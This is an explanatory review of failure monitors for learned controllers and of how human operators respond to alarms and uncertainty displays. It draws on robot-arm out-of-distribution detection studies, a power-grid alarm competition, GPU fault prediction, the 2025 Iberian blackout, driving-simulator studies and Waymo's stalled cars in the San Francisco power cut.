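In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) studied whether out-of-distribution detection makes reinforcement learning systems safer. They trained a simulated arm to carry a box to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 runs. They then changed one thing at a time, making the box twice as large in each dimension or 20 times as heavy, replacing it with a sphere, placing it near the table's edge, or letting it slide. They counted a drop as harmful if the object fell on the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm. For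 each harmful drop, they replayed the run repeatedly, stopping the arm one step earlier each time, until the drop no longer happened. On average, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change.

The three detectors in the study had average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90, yet they gave a timely alarm for only 52% to 65% of the harmful drops. They also raised alarms in 81% to 85% of the cases that needed no alarm. With the heavy box, the best detector gave a timely alarm for only 43% of drops, probably because the extra weight doesn't affect the readings until the arm starts to move the box.

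The figures for timely alarms somewhat understate the detectors' performance, because they appear to include drops that no alarm could have prevented. When the box slid, stopping the arm earlier would have prevented only 27 of 68 drops. If only preventable drops count, PEDM, the best of the three detectors, raised an alarm in time for about 81%. The false alarms are a more serious weakness. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is very sensitive but can't distinguish dangerous unfamiliar situations from harmless ones. They didn't run the detectors and the stop command together, so it is unknown how much safer the complete system would be.

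### When an alarm is worth acting on

A timely alarm can still cost more than it saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this for the simplest response, which is to stop the robot, reset it and start again. They measured every cost in resets and set the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1 resets. The break-even false-alarm rate is the rate at which acting on alarms costs exactly as much as never intervening:

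break-even rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × d × (saving per caught failure ÷ cost per false alarm)

One monitor raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT, about 137 of every 1,000 runs fail, and this monitor catches about 121 of them. Each catch saves an average of 87 wasted steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, so the total saving is about 11 resets. Each false alarm uses the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, counting the reset itself and the replacement attempt, minus the time saved by stopping early. The savings therefore offset only about nine false alarms among the 863 successful runs, a rate of 1.0%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms.

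Even with an ideal detector that recognized every failure at the first step, the false-alarm rate could be no higher than 2.8% to 3.3% with this controller and 2.0% to 2.4% with the other, π0.5.

The researchers also checked whether the usual metrics would have revealed the problem. They judged 15 combinations of a monitor and a test set by five criteria: three versions of AUROC, one score combining accuracy with speed, and the share of alarms that came before the horizon. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 verdicts. None of the 15 combinations passed on decision value, which measures whether acting on the alarms leads to smaller losses than never intervening. Although the verdicts overlap too much to count as independent tests, the usual metrics clearly tended to miss the problem.

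Part of the gap arises because a monitor can score well on the usual metrics by measuring elapsed time, as in the lander test. Every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so a step count alone had a perfect AUROC. When the researchers used only the early part of each run, the hand-movement monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

The method should carry over to any infrastructure with a simulator that can save and restore its state, as many digital twins and grid simulators can. The structure of the formula should also carry over, with rarer failures lowering the acceptable false-alarm rate and more serious failures raising it. The limit of 2.0% to 3.3%, however, depends on how losses were modelled for the robots. In that model, a failure wastes time but breaks nothing, and a reset always gives a fresh start for a loss equal to ten successful runs, whereas a grid operator has no such reset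 after a blackout.

In an invented example, a cooling plant has one unfamiliar hour in 720, and its detector catches 95% of such hours. Each alarm hands the plant to its fallback controller for an hour, which costs $20. If a missed hour does $5,000 of damage that the fallback would have prevented, the break-even false-alarm rate is 33%, and a detector with a 5% rate is well worth having. If a missed hour wastes $50 of electricity instead, a correct alarm saves $30 after the cost of the fallback. The break-even rate is then 0.20%, and the same detector loses money.

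More alarms are also tolerable when each response adds less cost. Using the alarms to start the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor. In the two main tests, it still didn't fall clearly below the cost of never intervening.

All these calculations depend on the monitor's false-alarm rate in operation, which can differ greatly from the rate its designers chose. One monitor with a target of 5% had a rate of 26.5% in new tests. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, found that monitors can also lose their ability to rank failures. On recordings of real robot arms, the average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.536 after a switch to another task or controller version.

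Their remedy refits the last layer of the monitor's network after every run, which raised the post-switch AUROC to 0.656. It also adjusts the alarm threshold after every successful run, raising it by 0.045 if there was a false alarm and lowering it by 0.005 otherwise. The threshold settles where about one successful run in ten sets off the alarm. This works because each robot run ends in a known success or failure. A cooling plant runs continuously, so somebody would have to review its alarms and decide which were false.

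### Warning a grid operator before a failure

Entrants in a 2021 competition had to build power-grid controllers that would warn an operator before failing. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. Each controller ran part of a simulated 118-bus grid for 24 separate weeks, making a decision every five minutes. An opponent program disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. If the grid could no longer supply all the demand, this counted as a blackout and the week ended early.

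A controller could raise an alarm at any step and had to name one of three regions as the source of the trouble. The organizers modeled the operator's attention as a budget of at most three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day. A controller with a full budget could therefore raise three alarms in quick succession but then had to wait 16 hours to raise another. The 431 false alarms in the opening example come to 14 a day, almost ten times the rate this budget allows.

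An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and it earned the most points at 35 minutes. The organizers considered ten minutes too short for an operator to study the problem, and an alarm more than an hour ahead too vague. A controller lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid alarm and earned 100 for a week without a blackout, whether or not it had raised alarms that week.

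The two best controllers each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures and the runner-up in four of eight, all 15 to 45 minutes before the blackout. In its other three failures, the winner raised its last alarm only ten minutes before the blackout. According to Marot and colleagues, such late alarms often followed the loss of a high-voltage line, after which the grid collapsed too quickly for an earlier warning. In one failure, the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and then had no budget left for another. The winner's scores suggest that only one of its five valid warnings named the right region.

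The winner averaged 0.63 alarms a day, or about 83 over roughly 132 simulated days, and five failures had a valid warning. Most of the other alarms came before trouble that the controller then handled itself, so an operator who took over at every alarm would usually have done so unnecessarily.

Marot and colleagues used a simple rule to show why it is hard to warn of a capable controller's failures. The rule raises an alarm when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 test runs with a controller that never acts, but in only 10 with a controller that searches for remedies, because that controller fixed many of the overloads that had used up the rule's alarm budget. The researchers then made the rule simulate the loss of each line that the opponent might attack. Valid warnings rose to 21 for the passive controller but only to 13 for the active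 one.

No operator took part in the competition, so the 35 minutes are the organizers' judgment of how long a person needs. Measured human response times would be a firmer basis for the time window.

### Hardware faults that give a day's notice

Some equipment fails slowly enough for a much longer warning. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Falcon, a system that predicted faults in the graphics processors (GPUs) of a computing cluster at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. Falcon illustrates the tradeoffs of warning well in advance, although it isn't a safeguard for a learned controller.

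Falcon uses a separate model for each kind of fault to estimate the risk of a repair ticket within the next six hours. It issues an alert only if enough of the latest estimates exceed a threshold, and then sends no more alerts about that fault for a set period. An alert counts as correct if the ticket follows within 48 hours, a window that ByteDance's operators considered useful for moving work to other machines or scheduling repairs.

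The table compares Falcon with an alternative based on ChatTime, a large general-purpose model for time series. Precision is the share of alerts that were correct, and recall is the share of faults with a correct alert.

| Fault | Falcon: precision / recall | Falcon: median lead time | ChatTime: precision / recall | ChatTime: median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed memory remapping | 61% / 42% | 22.0 h | 18% / 31% | 27.5 h |
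| Unknown power error | 22% / 70% | 35.6 h | 9% / 50% | 23.0 h |
| High temperature | 63% / 80% | 23.0 h | 63% / 33% | 14.0 h |
| Too many uncorrected errors | 67% / 33% | 17.3 h | 5% / 100% | 17.9 h |

For failed remapping, where a GPU can't replace a faulty part of its memory, ChatTime warned five and a half hours earlier than Falcon, but more than four in five of its warnings were false. For uncorrected errors, ChatTime caught every fault but raised false alarms in 121 other cases. A program that warned about every GPU all the time would have the longest lead time, so lead times are only comparable between detectors with similar precision.

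The lead times also leave out faults that the detector missed. Falcon's median of 22 hours for failed remapping covers only the 42% of cases it caught. If the missed cases counted as zero hours, the median would be zero.

ByteDance ran a version of Falcon for one month on more than 10,000 GPUs, with the threshold set for high precision. After each alert, work moved off the suspect machine and engineers tested the machine. They confirmed 40 of the 50 alerts. If Falcon scored every GPU on each of its runs, 20 minutes apart, it made over 21 million predictions that month, with ten unconfirmed alerts. Detecting rare faults requires a false-alarm rate that low, but setting the threshold to achieve it presumably made Falcon miss more faults. Sun and colleagues don't report how many it missed, because the total number of failures is confidential.

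### A grid collapse in 84 seconds

At the other extreme, the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal developed faster than staff could switch equipment, though no learned controller caused it. The times below come from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

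| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate, mainly in Spain and Portugal. |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second, slower oscillation runs across the European grid. |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise in many places. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW). |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW). |
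| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | Spain has lost all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, stops exporting. |

The first major disconnection came only 57 seconds after the voltage began to rise, and the last link was lost 27 seconds later. The plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed it higher and set off the next.

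Spain's shunt reactors also absorb reactive power, but at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Staff switch them by hand and had no time to connect the rest. They had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier because the oscillations had made the voltage dip.

A controller that decides every five minutes would have had a 28% chance of making a decision in those 84 seconds. An alarm with the competition's ideal lead time of 35 minutes would have had to come at about 11:58, before the first oscillation. An alarm with the shortest lead time that counted in the competition, ten minutes, would have come at about 12:23, just after the second oscillation.

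The oscillations were a sign of trouble, and operators in Spain and France had time to respond. They reduced exports and reconnected lines. This calmed the oscillations, the problem they could see, but raised the voltage closer to the levels at which plants disconnect.

The automatic defenses didn't stop the cascade either. Both countries' emergency programs cut off demand as designed, but their designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and this cascade came from high voltage. The expert panel recommends switching shunt reactors automatically and adopting defense plans that respond to fast voltage changes. Enlit World, a trade publication, reports that the panel also wants alarm settings that account for rapid voltage rises.

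The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves for controlling reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Operators can add such reserves without knowing which plant will disconnect first, so an early warning that a grid is in an unfamiliar state could be useful even if it can't predict the failure.

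## How people respond when automation shows its uncertainty

No operator took part in the grid competition, but researchers have measured people's responses in driving simulators, where they can stage a failure at an exact moment. The simulated car drives itself while the participant does something else, until the automation fails and the participant has to take over.

### A heartbeat on the dashboard

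Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, put 34 people in a simulator for a 20-minute motorway trip at 70 mph. While the car drove itself, the participants searched for shapes on a tablet. Fog varied the visibility between about 90 m and 1,000 m. One group also had an uncertainty display, which showed a beating heart beside a number that rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The screen turned red for half a second at each rise. Near the end of the trip, the system failed with a stopped vehicle ahead. Seven seconds before the car would have hit it, an alarm signalled the driver to take over.

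Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. Its lowest value during the takeover measures how close the driver came to a crash.

| Measure | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the alarm to the first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Lowest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

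The difference in reaction time was not statistically significant. The display group did better because they were better prepared. In the 40 seconds before the alarm, with the number at 140, they moved about 22% of their viewing time from the tablet to the road. The other group drove through the same fog, but their attention didn't shift significantly and their trust in the car stayed about the same.

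The display also had drawbacks. Its users reported more effort and completed fewer searches, even in clear air. Before the alarm, they spent 12% of their time looking at the display instead of the road.

These estimates are rough because they come from 34 people who each did one takeover. If the display had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference in time to collision this large about 3% of the time.

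### Symbols, bars and reasons

A simpler display can also help. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed drivers a symbol of an uncertain face in unclear situations. When the automation failed, these drivers had a longer time to collision than drivers without the symbol. They were also more aware that the automation could fail, yet they trusted it more, perhaps because a failure is less alarming after a warning. In the heartbeat study, however, trust rose and fell with visibility and was no higher overall.

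*Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (Kunze, 2019) reviews several other designs. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show how uncertain the automation was. Drivers who had the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers who didn't, but they took over faster. Large and colleagues (2019) had people make a simulated 30-minute commute on five consecutive days, with an emergency on the fourth. A screen showed the condition of each sensor on the car in green, amber or red. Drivers with this screen were quicker to look at the road and put a hand on the wheel.

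| Form of display | Example | Result compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no symbol | Uncertain face | Longer time to collision, higher trust |
| Graded level | Seven bars | Faster takeover, despite more time looking away |
| Nearly continuous level | Heartbeat with a number | Longer time to collision, no clear gain in speed, more effort |
| Stated reason | Condition of each sensor | Driver ready sooner |

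These studies used different cars, tasks and failures, so the table can't show which form is best, but each form has a weakness. A yes-or-no symbol depends entirely on one threshold. A level gives people time to adjust, but only if they keep looking at it, which participants in the heartbeat study particularly disliked. Kunze later built a display that drivers could notice without looking straight at it, which reduced the monitoring effort and kept the benefits for driving and trust.

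Operators know better where to look when a display gives the reason for its uncertainty. An operator of the cooling plant who reads "outdoor temperature 12 °C above the highest on record" might hire a portable chiller, but "uncertainty 0.83" doesn't suggest any particular action. Detail takes time to read, though, and Kunze found that showing a separate uncertainty for each function of the car can add to the driver's workload. The wording also matters. In a sorting test by Noah and colleagues (2017), which Kunze also reviews, people matched displays to levels of reliability more easily when the displays described the system's condition than when they described what the user should do.

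None of these experiments involved grid dispatchers, process operators or air traffic controllers. A dispatcher may have minutes to act where a driver has seconds, but must first work out what is wrong, while a driver can usually see the obstacle. Some newer experiments also do not measure when people intervene. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch driving videos twice a day for three days, with graphics showing how uncertain the car was about pedestrians and other vehicles. The researchers measured trust, perceived safety and mental workload. Because participants could not take control of the car, the study provides little evidence about whether the graphics would lead people to act earlier.

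### A display that stays low

In the heartbeat study, the researchers calculated the displayed number directly from the visibility and scheduled the failure for thick fog, so the display was at its maximum for 40 seconds before the alarm. This was a fair test of whether people use good information. A learned controller would have to get the number from something like an ensemble, whose members can agree on a wrong forecast. If they did, the display would stay low until the failure and give the operator no time to prepare.

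Displaying uncertainty could do harm if it stays low during a fault. Suppose a cooling-plant operator inspects the equipment every five minutes when the displayed uncertainty is high and every 30 minutes when it is low. A valve clogs, but the displayed uncertainty stays low, and the rooms will overheat in 20 minutes unless the operator finds the fault. Inspections every five minutes would catch it at least 15 minutes before then, but with 30 minutes between inspections, there is a one-in-three chance that the rooms overheat first.

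Some evidence suggests that people would behave like this operator. As the number on the heartbeat display fell, its users reported more trust and completed more searches, which is sensible if the number is right. But even at the lowest number, they didn't trust the car significantly more than the group without a display did, and they completed fewer searches than that group. No one in the experiment saw a falsely low number, so it can't establish whether a wrong display is worse than none. The risk from a wrong display is probably greater with one like Helldin's bars, which led drivers to look away for longer.

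### False alarms and alarm floods

People tend to ignore an alarm after too many false ones, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Psychologists distinguish compliance, responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, carrying on as normal when it doesn't. According to Kunze's review, false alarms reduce compliance and missed faults reduce reliance.

Three experiments in the same review are closer to control-room work than driving is. Participants watched gauges for abnormal values, and each gauge had an automated aid that alerted them when it detected one.

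Keller and Rice (2010) had 36 people monitor two gauges, each with an automated aid, while doing another task. One aid was always right, and the other was right 70%, 85% or 100% of the time. When that aid was imperfect, people monitored the gauge with the perfect aid no better than the other one. The poorer aid had apparently lowered their trust in both. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) found a weaker version of this effect with eight gauges, even though seven of the aids were perfect.

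Rice and Geels (2010) tested 99 people with four gauges and found that knowing how reliable each aid was is a partial remedy. People who knew this made more accurate decisions and better judged when to depend on an aid. Kunze cautions that in the two-gauge experiment the gauges looked alike and the aids used the same voice, which may have encouraged people to treat them as one system.

Adding an unproven novelty alarm to a control panel could therefore make operators less responsive to the temperature alarms beside it. Giving the new alarm a different look and sound might help, and so might showing operators how often it has been right.

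Control rooms already have guidance on how many alarms an operator can handle. Two widely used references are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Their usual target in steady operation is about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood, which an operator can't be expected to manage.

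The hypothetical detector with 14 false alarms a day would use only about a tenth of that daily allowance. But the allowance covers every alarm on the panel, and it limits the number of alarms regardless of how many are real. Fewer than 3% of the detector's alarms would be real, so operators could learn to ignore it even if it stayed within the allowance.

An average also doesn't show the most important moments, such as when the novelty alarm might go off on a 42 °C day in the same few minutes as alarms for water temperature, pressure and room temperature. Even though each alarm would be correct, there could be too many for one person to work through.

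### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

People who supervise driverless taxis faced a similar flood on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, which runs the taxis, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. The software sometimes also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car can safely proceed. The car waits for the answer, which usually arrives promptly.

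The four-way-stop rule mostly worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The delays came from the requests for confirmation. The times below combine Waymo's filing with the city's account, the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
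| About 12:00 | Some signals are already dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble. |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because some of its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual number, and replies slow down. |
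| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes. |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew. Ten minutes later they are still on hold. |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service. |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of incidents than at any other time that day. |

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, about two for each car. It includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as those in heavy traffic, and doesn't show how long the cars stood still. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. People had to retrieve at least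 63 cars by hand, though some of these were parked out of the way.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One blocked transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes that many more incidents went unrecorded because staff were busy with the emergency. It also acknowledges that the cars' effect is hard to separate from the power cut's. Emergency calls were about 40% above average, and the large majority didn't involve driverless cars.

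The software recognized the dark signals, and the cars that waited had sent requests for help, so this was not a silent failure. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that it appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

But the surge in requests doesn't explain everything. More than two hours before it began, the car at the substation was already in the firefighters' way. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services had also caused trouble before. In June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. On the day of the power cut, they made 31 calls and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

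### One question from hundreds of cars

The fleet as a whole was in an unfamiliar state because hundreds of cars met dark traffic signals on the same evening, although a dark signal was familiar to each car individually. Waymo says its confirmation requests dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). This can be enough if the cars need help at different times. Waymo hasn't said how many requests it received on 20 December or how long each took. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven companies that answered a Senate inquiry disclosed how often remote staff intervene.

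An invented example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Ten assistants look after 500 cars, and each request takes one assistant a minute, so together they can answer ten requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request per 100 minutes of driving. That makes five requests a minute, which leaves half the assistants free.

In a power cut, each car sends a request after every 25 minutes of driving. Ten answers a minute can keep only 10 × 25 = 250 cars moving. The other 250 stand still, each waiting about 25 minutes for an answer. Requests per car have risen only fourfold, but the wait has gone from almost nothing to about 25 minutes.

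Real streets could make this worse, because a waiting car blocks others. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

Learned controllers in buildings could have the same problem. If one on-call engineer supports 20 cooling plants and each needs help for a few hours a year, two plants will rarely need help at once. But during a heat wave, all 20 could need help on the same afternoon, especially if they run copies of the same controller trained on similarly mild summers.

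### What Waymo changed

In the invented example, either doubling the staff or halving the number of requests would cut the wait to a minute or two. For a rare event, halving the requests is much cheaper. Waymo's main change lets the company mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmation requests they send.

Waymo also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. A count across the fleet can distinguish a citywide power cut from a broken signal, which one car's readings can't do. In December, such an alert might still have come late, since requests didn't rise much above normal until about 5 p.m. The cars had been crossing dark signals since noon, so a count of those signals could have given several hours' notice.

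An earlier alert would help only if somebody acted on it. Waymo's managers already knew about the power cut during the afternoon. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports from the March hearing that the utility's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. Waymo also did not immediately cancel trips in progress, because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after the service had stopped. A warning has to come early enough to leave time both to decide to stop the service and to clear the streets.

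Waymo says it has also given its emergency phone line staff more training and now prioritizes the most urgent problems. The city wants binding rules, and SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and joint exercises to test them. Regulators have taken up part of the subject. CPUC staff asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during disruptions, and Waymo provided it in May (CPUC, 2026).

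A blackout marker does not cover other disruptions, such as the gridlock involving Waymo cars during San Francisco's holiday celebrations on 4 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then called for statewide standards for major events as well as emergencies.

### Human review or automatic fallback

Waymo's change shifts some decisions from people to an automatic rule. The case for this is strong when an event affects many cars at once, because each car has its own copy of the rule and doesn't have to queue for a person's decision. Similarly, a cooling plant with its own conventional controller can switch to it during a heat wave, regardless of conditions at other plants.

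Human review can help when a fixed rule misses something a person would notice. During the power cut, police directed traffic at some intersections, where treating the signal as a four-way stop could be wrong. Such situations are more common in a large blackout, which is also when the new marker reduces human checks.

Cars that proceed too readily also cause problems. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since barred Waymo's cars from freeways after some drove through construction zones. There is no indication that the changes made after the power cut contributed to those incidents, but a designer who reduces needless stops has to check that cars still stop when they should.

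Human advice can also be wrong. All seven companies in the Senate inquiry claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous instructions from remote staff. Senator Markey's office, which ran the inquiry, says that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on that claim. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed the need to regulate remote assistance.

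A time limit could combine the two approaches. A car would send its request and wait, say, 30 seconds. If no answer came, it would pull out of the traffic lane where it could, instead of staying at the intersection. On a quiet day, nearly every car would get a human check. When many cars sent requests at once, those that could would clear the road on their own, and staff could concentrate on the ones that were stuck. Designers would have to choose the default action carefully, because stopping is fairly safe for one car but not for several hundred, just as leaving the settings alone can be harmful in a power grid.

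### Keeping operators in practice

An automatic fallback leaves people with less to do, so they may lose the skill to step in. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became worse at detecting automation failures as the failures became rarer. Participants in their own study had just practiced for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency maneuvers. An operator whose last takeover was a year ago would probably do worse than those participants, with or without an uncertainty display.

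Remote assistants answer routine requests all day but may never have dealt with hundreds at once. The joint exercises that SFMTA proposed would give them and the city's dispatchers some practice at that.

A cooling plant could schedule regular hours under manual control. Four hours a month is about 0.5% of the year, so if the plant used 10% more energy during those hours, its annual consumption would rise by only about 0.05%. Most sessions would fall in ordinary weather, so the staff would also need a simulator to practice for a 42 °C day.
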